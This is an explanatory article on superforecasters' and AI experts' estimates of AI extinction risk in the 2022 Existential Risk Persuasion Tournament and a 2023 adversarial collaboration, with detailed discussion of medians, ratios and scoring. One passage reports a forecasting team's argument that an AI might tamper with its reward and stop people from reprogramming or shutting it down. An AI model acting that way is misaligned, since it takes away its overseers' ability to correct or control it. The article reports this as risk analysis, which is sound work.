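# Superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates of AI extinction risk since the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

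## Who was asked, and what the probabilities measure

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, two groups estimated how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause human extinction. One group was 89 superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The other was 80 experts on AI and other large-scale dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics. The median AI expert put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute's account of the tournament's AI forecasts. Few people changed their minds during four months of argument, despite cash prizes for persuasive reasoning.

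The same institute has studied the disagreement again several times. In 2023 it ran an eight-week debate between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who doubted the danger. In 2025 it scored the tournament's short-term forecasts. Since the middle of that year it has also surveyed a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), about once a month. It is hard to tell whether this later evidence has brought the two groups closer to agreement, because both the people and the question changed from one study to the next.

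### The institute, the superforecasters and the experts

The Forecasting Research Institute studies how to make forecasts better and more useful for decisions. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania whose earlier research the institute builds on (*About FRI*). In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024), Karger, an economist and the institute's research director, said that he and Tetlock applied for the tournament's funding in 2021. He said they could find only scattered personal estimates of such risks and no systematic survey of a large group's views.

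The term "superforecaster" comes from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments funded by the US government. Volunteers put probabilities on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be. Those who proved exceptionally accurate became superforecasters, regardless of their credentials. A participant in the project, writing in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, estimates that it takes about 100 questions to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one, and recalls that building such a record took nine months of formal forecasting. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) puts superforecasters at about 1.5% of a pool of people who had volunteered out of interest.

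Superforecasters' record of accuracy covers short periods. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's report on its 2023 study, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note that most evidence on human forecasting concerns geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In one comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days. A forecast made in 2022 about 2100 covers a period more than a hundred times as long. There is a little evidence on periods in between. Tetlock and co-authors found that, on some types of question, experts could still beat simple extrapolation from past frequencies 25 years out, though they were much less accurate than over two years.

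"AI expert" is a looser label than "superforecaster." For the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks and asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research staff then decided which of them were experts and in which fields. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger called the result a "convenience sample," meaning people who were available and willing, with no claim that they represent their profession. Only about 30 of the 80 experts answered the AI risk questions as specialists in AI. The experts also had closer ties than the superforecasters to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long taken AI risk seriously. About 42% of the experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage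 from the tournament report that a reader quotes beneath the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

Recruitment may have narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters rather than inflated it. Karger pointed out that the most worried experts may have been too busy to spend four months on forecasts, and that three superforecasters declined the invitation because they thought the risks were not serious. Nobody knows how large these effects were.

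The 2023 study instead chose two groups because they disagreed about the risk. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers with knowledge of AI, all of whom the institute expected to put the risk above 10%. It found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and through a wider search. The skeptic group came from tournament participants who had put AI extinction below 1%, and two of its 11 members were experts. So the skeptics were not all superforecasters, and the concerned group does not represent AI experts in general. LEAP recruited its experts separately.

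### Three different outcomes

The studies have asked about three outcomes, all of them terrible.

An AI catastrophe is an event caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive (about 800 million) die within five years. The tournament defined AI extinction as AI wiping out humanity or reducing it to fewer than 5,000 people. The 2023 study asked instead about existential catastrophe, which covers both extinction and a collapse without recovery. A collapse counts if it begins before 2100 and, for at least a million years afterwards, either the population stays below one million or the world's yearly output stays below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars.

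These definitions overlap but are not strictly nested. If AI cut humanity to 4,000 people and their descendants repopulated the planet, the tournament would count it as extinction, but the 2023 study would not count it as an existential catastrophe. The reverse would be true if half a million people survived and the population never recovered. A slow population decline from falling births could end in extinction without meeting the five-year condition for a catastrophe. Forecasts depend heavily on how severe an outcome each definition requires, and probably little on cases like these.

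In the tournament, the AI experts gave a median of 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 3% for AI extinction. The superforecasters gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Comparing the experts' extinction estimate from one year with their catastrophe estimate from another could show a fourfold increase even if no expert had changed their mind.

In the 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The skeptic group's median was 1%, roughly ten times its figure for existential catastrophe. The concerned group's median was 32%, compared with 25% for existential catastrophe at the start of the study and 20% at the end. The change in wording therefore made a much larger proportional difference to the skeptics' answer. The report suggests several reasons why skeptics might separate the two outcomes so sharply,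 including the difficulty of killing people in remote places and the chance that societies would respond in time.

People who are worried about AI can also distinguish extinction from other disasters. One reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* broadly shared the concerned group's probabilities. But the reader thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than other extremely bad outcomes from AI, and so found the focus on extinction confusing.

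In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2120, and writers often quote this estimate beside the tournament's figures. Ord counts any destruction of humanity's long-term potential as an existential catastrophe, which could happen with billions of people still alive. Hadshar warns that Ord's estimate and the tournament's are not directly comparable.

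### Medians, and two ways to measure the gap

Each group's figure is a median, the middle answer when the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. In a group of 11, that is the sixth person's answer. With probabilities this small, a single person's answer can dominate the mean (the ordinary average). At the start of the 2023 study, the skeptics' answers ranged from 0.0000001% to 3%, with a median of 0.1% and a mean of 0.54%. The 3% answer alone accounted for about half of that mean.

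The size of the gap between the concerned group and the skeptics also depends on whether medians or means are compared. The concerned group's initial median was 25%, which was 250 times the skeptics' median. Its initial mean was 28.4%, about 53 times the skeptics' mean.

A median doesn't show how far above it the high estimates go, which may matter to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention. *Metaculus and medians*, an essay on a public forecasting site, gives an example from a monkeypox outbreak. The site's median forecast was about 250,000 infections, while the mean of the same distribution was about 1.7 million, because the distribution gave some weight to a very large epidemic. The median is safer for tracking whether a group has changed its mind, though, since one newcomer with an extreme view can hardly shift it. It can still move without anyone changing their mind if enough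 people on one side of the middle drop out.

Two medians can be compared by subtraction or division. For the tournament, the difference between 3% and 0.38% is 2.6 percentage points, and the ratio is about 8. The difference and the ratio don't always rise or fall together. The second and third rows of the table below show invented results for a pair of surveys in which both groups become less worried.

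| | AI experts | Superforecasters | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 8 |
| Invented survey A | 4% | 0.5% | 3.5 | 8 |
| Invented survey B | 2% | 0.1% | 1.9 | 20 |

Between surveys A and B, the gap between the groups' estimates falls by almost half in percentage points, but the ratio rises from 8 to 20. Whether the groups converged therefore depends on the measure.

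Karger advised Rodriguez and Harris to look at the ratio between probabilities when calculating expected damage. If the probability is ten times higher, so is the expected damage, and spending ten times as much on prevention may be worthwhile. The difference in percentage points matters more when the aim is to keep a risk below a fixed level. A government willing to tolerate at most a 5% chance of AI catastrophe would need to act if it accepted the experts' estimate of 12%, but not if it accepted the superforecasters' 2%.

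Ratios also have a weakness, because they depend heavily on the smaller number and people may not handle very small numbers well. The institute separately surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%. When it showed the same people the known probabilities of some rare events and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million. That is a drop of about 2 percentage points but a 600,000-fold change as a ratio. Some of these people seem to have picked the lowest number on offer, perhaps as a way of saying "very unlikely". As of 2024 the institute had not tried this with superforecasters or experts, who are presumably steadier, but the result is a reason not to read much into the difference between a ratio of 8 and a ratio of 10.

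### Judging a forecast about 2100

Forecasting tournaments normally pay people by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they actually believe. A common rule sets a penalty equal to the squared error. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* but reports *q*, the penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it does not. The forecaster's expected penalty is therefore *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

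Forecasts of extinction by 2100 are hard to reward or check. The tournament's organisers set money aside to pay for accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030, but few people will think harder today for a bonus at the end of the century. If humanity survives, the median expert will have given that outcome a 97% chance and the median superforecaster a 99.6% chance, so survival would barely favour either group. If humanity does not survive, no forecasters will be left to receive a bonus. Only the short-range questions can be scored so far, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on them overall.

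Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, proposed also rewarding people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. The institute calls this skill intersubjective accuracy, and the reward scheme is called reciprocal scoring. Scott Alexander explains in *Mantic Monday 11/15* why it might work. Several teams each try to guess the others' answers without seeing them. If every team expects the others to aim for the truth, each team's best guess at those answers is its own best estimate of the truth.

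The argument depends on whose answers people have to predict. Karger said that a sensible person asked to guess what a random passer-by thinks about a hard question might just answer 50%.

There is some experimental support for reciprocal scoring. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, randomly assigned members of the public to different payment schemes for forecasting questions that would soon have answers. Karger later described the sample as about 1,500 people in three equal groups. One group was not rewarded for accuracy, another was paid under a proper scoring rule, and the third was paid for matching the forecasts of a set of superforecasters. The last two did about equally well, and both beat the unrewarded group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, notes that these participants were predicting a separate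 panel of proven forecasters, whereas reciprocal scoring proper has groups predict one another. The experiment also provides little evidence about questions on which nobody, including superforecasters, has a track record.

For each long-range question in the tournament, participants gave their own probability and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer. They were paid for accuracy only on those predictions. The 3% and 0.38% figures are medians of participants' own, unrewarded probabilities.

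Participants who best predicted others' forecasts tended to see less danger. Matt Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, reports that the fifth of superforecasters who predicted others best put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the fifth who predicted worst put it at 7%. Clancy suggests that the better predictors plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best, which would favor the low estimates. But the pattern could also arise because people often assume that others think much as they do. Anyone far above the middle who assumes this will predict the others badly, whether or not their own estimate is right. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters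 as a group outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting fellow superforecasters, a small circle who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

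## 2022: the tournament and the gap it found

### Four stages of forecasting

The tournament opened in June 2022, and participants made their last changes on 31 October. It had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so the two numbers must have been swapped. The tournament's working paper classes 32 of the 80 experts as specialists in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate. The other 15 studied long-run dangers to humanity in general.

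All participants answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, including questions outside their own field. They also each received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the team spent about six months writing definitions. Earlier writers had used "AI risk" for everything from public annoyance to human extinction, which made their estimates almost impossible to compare.

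In the first stage, each participant made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams, mixing experts from all the fields, and asked each team to discuss the questions and revise its forecasts. In the third stage, they merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise its own once more. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, more than five million words in total.

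Participants earned money for accuracy on questions up to 2030 and, on later questions, for predicting the two groups' answers. The organisers also gave prizes for good written rationales, aiming to reward explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This is hard to judge for a question about 2100, because nobody yet knows whether changing a forecast made it more accurate.

This scheme gave participants a good reason to learn what the other side thought, but much less reason to agree with it. A superforecaster who predicted the experts' median of 3% exactly would earn the full reward for that prediction, whether or not they changed their own estimate.

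### The size of the gap

The table gives the medians that Hadshar reports for AI, from 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts (29 for extinction).

| Outcome | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.34 | 35 |
| AI catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 4.3 | 7 |
| AI catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 9.9 | 6 |
| AI extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 200 |
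| AI extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.1 | 37 |
| AI extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 8 |

At longer time horizons, the gap was wider in percentage points but smaller as a ratio. The ratio of 200 for extinction by 2030 is the least trustworthy number in the table because it depends on a superforecaster median of one in a million, and people's estimates are unreliable at that scale. The superforecasters also disagreed among themselves. In an exchange beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a member of the research team said that superforecasters' first-stage answers to this question ranged from zero to 21.9%.

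For 2100, the experts and superforecasters disagree mostly about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all. The experts' median for extinction is a quarter of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' is a little under a fifth. These fractions are fairly close, though they are only crude estimates of how likely a catastrophe would be to end in extinction. For 2050 the fractions differ more, at about 22% for the experts and 4% for the superforecasters.

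The groups differed less on other dangers, at least in percentage points. In the figures Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris, nuclear experts put the chance of human extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.5% and superforecasters put it at 0.07%, a gap of less than half a percentage point, compared with 2.6 for AI. The ratios between the two groups' estimates were similar, at about 7 for nuclear war and 8 for AI. The gap in percentage points was larger for AI because both groups thought it the most likely cause of extinction, and a similar ratio between larger estimates produces a larger difference.

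The tournament's funders worried that detailed discussion of engineered pathogens could spread dangerous information, so the organisers left those questions out of the main event and put them in a single survey afterwards. In that survey, superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 and a 0.0018% chance from natural ones. Participants had not debated these estimates in teams, so a gap between superforecasters and experts on biological risk would not be directly comparable to the gap on AI.

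The two groups gave almost identical estimates for natural hazards such as asteroid impacts, at about 0.004% by 2100. This result is evidence against Karger's earlier idea that experts might give higher numbers for every danger. Forecasters can use a long physical record to estimate natural hazards, but no comparable record exists for advanced AI systems or full-scale nuclear wars.

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. This may explain why they did not always put AI first when dividing resources between risks. The organisers asked all participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and a $50 billion budget in a world that had so far spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. Although their estimates of extinction risk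 from AI differed eightfold, both groups gave AI the largest share on every question, with one exception. When superforecasters answered the $50 billion question again after the tournament, they put nuclear risk first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters considered AI underfunded at the margin but still believed that nuclear risk deserved more in total.

### Capable AI and its consequences

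The superforecasters and AI experts disagreed much more about AI risk than about what AI would be able to do. One question was when a single AI system would pass four tests: a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, expert questions across many fields, programming problems like those in job interviews, and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, learned from at most 100 hours of play. The AI experts' median date was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050.

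The two groups disagreed far more about economic growth. Karger said the AI experts gave about a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The superforecasters gave this 2% or 3%. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put only a 13% chance on artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, although they had expected a system to pass the four tests by 2060. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. Many superforecasters could evidently imagine a machine passing demanding tests without transforming the economy.

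Differing views on when such AI would arrive and how it would affect the economy appear to explain some of the groups' disagreement about extinction, but a good deal remains. If timing were the only cause, the gap should close once both groups assume that such AI has arrived, and the same survey allows a rough check of this. Among those who answered it, the median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 had been 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for AI experts. When respondents assumed AGI by 2070, the medians were 1% and 6%. The ratio fell from about 9 to 6, while the gap grew from 1.8 to 5 percentage points. When they instead assumed a year of explosive economic growth by 2070, the medians were 1% and 3%.

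One flaw in the check is that the follow-up questions were about human extinction and their wording did not require AI to be the cause. In the main tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was 1%. The apparent jump from 0.225% to 1% might therefore be partly because people also counted nuclear war or disease. Also, only 23 AI experts answered the follow-up questions.

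### The arguments the teams recorded

Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments, and research assistants then condensed the whole discussion. Karger cautioned that the published account reflects their judgement of what mattered.

Participants with low forecasts emphasized how hard it would be to kill almost everyone. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples, who need nothing from the wider world. Either population is larger than the 5,000 survivors that would prevent extinction under the tournament's definition. Another team argued that only some humans would be rivals to an AI at war with humanity, so it would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate raccoons. Some participants also argued that an AI that wanted to kill everyone would first need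 chips, mines and robot factories, and that building these would give the world's armed forces time to attack it.

Participants with high forecasts replied that an AI could cause extinction without hunting people down. It might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metals corroding, or cool the planet because computers run better in the cold. Such changes would reach even remote places like the Sahara and Papua New Guinea. This is a good answer to the argument that people in remote places would survive, but it assumes an AI with power over the whole planet's environment. One team expected AGI to invent technologies that nobody has yet contemplated. That may be right, but an argument that relies on unknown inventions is difficult to examine.

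The argument about remote survivors cannot explain most of the gap. An AI catastrophe requires the deaths of only a tenth of humanity, which an AI could cause without reaching isolated villages, yet the experts' median for that outcome was still nearly six times the superforecasters'. Some forecasters with low estimates argued that even 10% would be hard to reach. One team doubted that intelligence alone would be enough to make a devastating pathogen, because the work would also require extensive laboratory experiments and perhaps the cooperation of the intended victims.

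The most detailed argument that an AI might have a motive to harm people came from a team that included an AI expert. Developers train many AI systems by giving them a numerical reward for doing well. A sufficiently capable system might find it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it. If people noticed, they would want to reprogram the system or shut it down. A system able to foresee that response could protect its reward only by taking away people's ability to interfere, and the team thought this would probably be catastrophic. The argument applies even if the AI has no hatred of people, but it assumes that the system plans far ahead and cares about future reward. The low forecasters were not convinced that AI would be like that. One team thought that an AI meddling in human affairs would more likely control people than destroy them, because people are useful. It also asked why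 an AI would fight over the Earth when far more resources lie beyond it.

The teams also disagreed about what people would let AI do. Low forecasters expected humans to keep AI away from nuclear weapons. One team argued that faster decisions would bring no benefit, because a nuclear exchange has built-in delays, and that a machine misreading its sensors would be a serious danger. High forecasters agreed about the danger but doubted it would stop anyone. They said armed forces already want to respond faster to a suspected attack and may wrongly believe that an AI would make fewer mistakes. They also expected companies to hand over control for efficiency, and thought a single careless developer might be enough to undermine everyone else's caution.

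These disagreements depended on how fast forecasters expected AI to improve. Forecasters with low risk estimates noted that enthusiasts had been wrong before, and that some researchers expected deep learning, the method behind current systems, to need another fundamental breakthrough. Those with higher estimates pointed to recent surprises, such as the ability of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, to do simple arithmetic without being programmed to. One team cited a forecasting contest in which participants had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety, though the team acknowledged that this was an isolated data point. The contest was relevant to the concerns that capabilities would grow quickly and that safety research would not keep up.

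### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger and colleagues find it puzzling that neither group persuaded the other. An ideal reasoner should treat a thoughtful, well-informed person's very different view as evidence. When two such reasoners share all their evidence, their views should normally move closer together, but the participants' views hardly did.

Karger and colleagues favour the explanation that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and felt freer to do so when nobody could prove them wrong for decades. They note that the participants most convinced of AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, where a wrong forecast might soon embarrass them. They also note that these participants overestimated how many others shared their long-term worries.

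The first of these observations also fits an innocent explanation. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after it passes some threshold will give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. Several teams recorded arguments of this kind, about systems that improve themselves and then advance very suddenly. The second observation is harder to explain innocently, since a belief about AI should not make anyone worse at guessing what other people think. But it concerns only strong believers in AI risk. The superforecasters barely changed their estimates either, and this evidence does not show whether they were reasoning well or were just as attached to their first answers.

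Karger's comparison of the third of participants with the highest AI risk estimates and the third with the lowest found little difference between their median short-run forecasts. This points to a simpler obstacle, the lack of a nearby event to argue about. People could agree about the next two years while disagreeing about the end of the century. Some participants also complained that few people engaged seriously with AI, an objection that the 2023 study tried to address.

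Forecasts seem to have changed little in the months after the tournament. A reader's comment on Hadshar's account quotes Scott Alexander's blog as saying that the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, and that they mostly kept their forecasts. Another participant, who had put AI extinction at 22%, commented that the published results had hardly affected that estimate, but that it would now be higher. A handful of people can't represent all 169 participants, but nothing in these reports suggests that the two groups' forecasts were getting closer.

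### What the best predictors of other people believed

AI experts showed the strongest link between predicting other people's forecasts accurately and giving lower estimates of risk. In Hadshar's figures, the top-scoring fifth of AI experts gave a median of 3% for AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the AI experts. Their median for AI extinction was 0.24%, below the median for all superforecasters. The top fifth of superforecasters gave medians of 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction. The gap between the two groups was smaller among these high scorers, with the experts' median less than twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and less than three times for extinction.

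The top fifth of AI experts was five people, so one different participant could have changed their median a great deal. Their median is therefore weak evidence that the best-informed people on each side nearly agreed that the risk was low.

The scoring may also have favoured low estimates for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. Suppose two participants wrongly assume that everybody shares their view, and the score depends on the error in percentage points. The first believes the risk of extinction is 20% and misses the experts' median by 17 points and the superforecasters' by almost 20. The second believes it is one in a million and misses by 3 points and 0.4 points. The first scores much worse for the same mistake, but would score better if the rule measured errors as ratios. So the pattern is evidence about the true risk only if skill at predicting other people's estimates carries over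 to predicting events, and if the scoring did not bias the ranking.

There is some evidence on the first condition. Hadshar says that people who are good at predicting other people's forecasts also tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, but that nobody knows whether this holds for long-range ones. The superforecasters were better at predicting other people's forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no clear advantage for them over experts in the experts' own fields on the short-range questions that have since resolved.

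Skilled forecasters do not always give low estimates of AI risk. A reader of the institute's summary pointed out that 13 members of Samotsvety, a small forecasting group, had given a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe. The tournament's 2.13% was for mass death, a different outcome, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Someone replying for the institute agreed that the difference was large enough to suggest a real disagreement. The respondent cited the tournament's larger sample and its incentives as reasons to prefer its figure, but guessed that Samotsvety's members had spent longer on the question and knew more about the technology.

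### Who volunteered, and who stayed

The most common objection to the expert figures is that the tournament attracted experts who were already worried. Of the experts, 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Those experts could easily have raised the expert median above that of the profession as a whole.

If the 42% also applied to the 30 AI experts who answered the catastrophe question, about 13 of them would be attendees. Removing those 13 would lower the median most if they had given the 13 highest answers. The median of the remaining 17 would then be the ninth-lowest of the original 30 answers, instead of the midpoint between the fifteenth and sixteenth. That drop could be large or small, depending on how the answers were spread. The attendance figure also can't distinguish people who worry about AI because of the company they keep from those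 who sought out that company after studying AI and becoming worried.

A reader of Hadshar's account suggested that the background material might also have influenced the experts. The tournament's documents listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them 5%. If experts were more reluctant than superforecasters to depart from that number, the documents would explain part of the gap. The participant who gave 22% suspected that anchoring instead lowered estimates, because people may have treated Toby Ord's 10% as the highest respectable estimate and stayed below it. Both groups had the same documents, so anchoring can explain a gap only if one group was more susceptible, which the tournament did not test.

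The working paper concedes the selection objection in its appendix on recruitment, which says that those who signed up cannot be claimed to represent the experts in each field. Karger's point about worried experts who were too busy to take part suggests the opposite bias.

Dropout adds to the difficulty, since 51% of the experts left during the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Forecasting for months is a strange commitment for a busy specialist, though not for a superforecaster, so the experts who stayed were probably unusual in some way. They may have been more open to unorthodox ideas, which could raise their estimates of AI risk, or they may just have had more free time. Dropout also makes the experts' steadiness harder to interpret. If those whom the superforecasters had partly persuaded were more likely to lose interest and leave, the remaining experts would look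 more stubborn than the original group. Measuring persuasion properly would require comparing the same people's first and last answers and finding out what those who left thought when they did.

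## 2023: eight weeks of argument between concerned experts and skeptics

The tournament may have changed so few minds because its participants had too little time with the arguments about AI. The blogger Scott Alexander raised this objection in July 2023, in a post that Rosenberg and colleagues quote. He suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments for AI extinction risk before, possibly including some AI experts who worked on something like robot arms. The tournament gave them a couple of months to discuss AI risk among a dozen other questions, and Alexander doubted that this was enough even for a smart person.

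Other people had made complaints similar to Alexander's. Damien Laird recalled in a March 2023 post-mortem that comments and chat messages had dwindled as the tournament went on. Peter McCluskey, who took part, later described a problem on the worried side. After so much time on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, McCluskey was surprised to meet smart people who thought recent AI progress was mostly hype, and was not ready to argue with them. If Alexander was right, superforecasters who spent longer on AI should have become more worried, and the institute had just finished a study that could test this.

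### Two months on one question

The study ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023. It used adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. All 22 participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, once at the start and again at the end. In between, they argued and looked for events before 2030 that might change their estimates.

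Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters. Like the typical superforecaster, all 11 had given low estimates of AI extinction risk in the tournament. The institute chose these 11 because their written reasoning had impressed its staff or other participants. It found the concerned experts through Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism community, and several of them had strong public records on short-run forecasts.

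Before the debate, the institute asked the skeptics to read *Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky's essay series on how AI could transform the world, along with other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of the skeptics also attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarize each other's positions. Institute staff moderated about 35 of these calls. They also ran an online forum, where they started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when an exchange became combative.

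The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. This difference makes the study a better test of Alexander's objection than of the opposite one, that AI experts talk too much to people who agree with them. The skeptics had a reading list and seminars on the case for worry, while the concerned group had no equivalent for the case against it.

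### How far the estimates moved

The table shows each group's estimates of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

| | Concerned, start | Concerned, end | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 25% | 20% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Mean | 28.4% | 23.8% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Lowest | 4% | 2.4% | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% |
| Highest | 65% | 55% | 3% | 2% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, and the ratio between them fell from 250 to 167. Almost all of the narrowing of the gap came from the concerned group, because the skeptics' median rose by only 0.02 percentage points. The means converged less, because the skeptics' mean fell, and the ratio between the means hardly changed, from 53 before the study to 52 after it.

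Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and none raised theirs. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. Another skeptic's estimate rose only because the original figure contained a typing error.

Three of the six concerned participants who became less worried cited how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and AI risk had suddenly become a mainstream subject. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because they thought the change in public debate made developers more likely to coordinate or slow down. Another went from 25% to 20% because the people who mattered were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after deciding that the European Union and the United States might well adopt regulation that would reduce the danger.

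Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans arose. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover", so they may have been just as worried, but about a slightly different outcome. The third gave no explanation.

The three who mentioned policy account for most of the movement. The concerned group's mean fell by 4.6 percentage points, or about 51 points summed over 11 people, and these three contributed 38 of the 51 if the figures they quoted were their first and last estimates. So the debate probably did less than the medians suggest. It may still have influenced these three. The person who moved to 18% had left regulation out of their original reasoning and had since thought about it more deeply, which a good discussion could prompt. The study had no comparison group that only followed the news for those eight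 weeks, which would have helped to separate the effect of the debate from that of the news.

Scientists who run experiments with their rivals don't often give up their theories either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of such scientists, about 34% said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. A larger share of the 2023 participants, 15 of 22, changed their estimates for reasons other than a typing error, but a scientist who reports a change of belief presumably means something bigger than a move from 21% to 18%. Some of the scientists also had results from joint studies to learn from, while the forecasters had each other's arguments and the news.

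The study had 11 people on each side, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how a typical superforecaster or AI expert would respond to the same treatment. It is more useful as a check on the claim that skeptics would change their minds if they spent enough time on the subject. If lack of time had been the main obstacle, some of the 11 skeptics should have ended up far above where they began, but none finished above 2%. Alexander's objection still holds in a weaker form, because the institute had picked skeptics who could defend a low estimate well, and superforecasters who had thought less about AI might have been easier to persuade.

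The peer-reviewed version, which Tetlock (2025) lists in *Tetlock CV Oct 2025* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. It has a partly different list of authors and is 17 pages long, while the 2024 report has more than 70 pages before its appendices. The subtitle changed from the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration to its "limits," which is a fair description of a debate in which the estimates moved so little.

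### Whether each side understood the other

After 80 hours on the debate, the two groups seemed to understand each other's arguments. At the end of the study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and each group's account of its own case mostly matched the other group's account of it.

The skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned group's account of the skeptics' view included all of these arguments. Both groups' accounts of the case for worry included the speed of recent progress, the pressure on developers to be careless, and the difficulty of alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend.

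The two groups' accounts also differed. One of the skeptics' main arguments was that 2100 is too soon for an AI capable of causing extinction. The concerned group did not include this among the main points in its account of the skeptics' case, although at least two of its members mentioned how long it takes to work new technology into the economy. The skeptics often credited the concerned group with the argument that people should prepare for terrible outcomes even when they are unlikely, but the concerned group offered this much less often as one of its own best arguments. It is a reason to spend money on prevention, and someone can accept it without raising their estimate of the risk.

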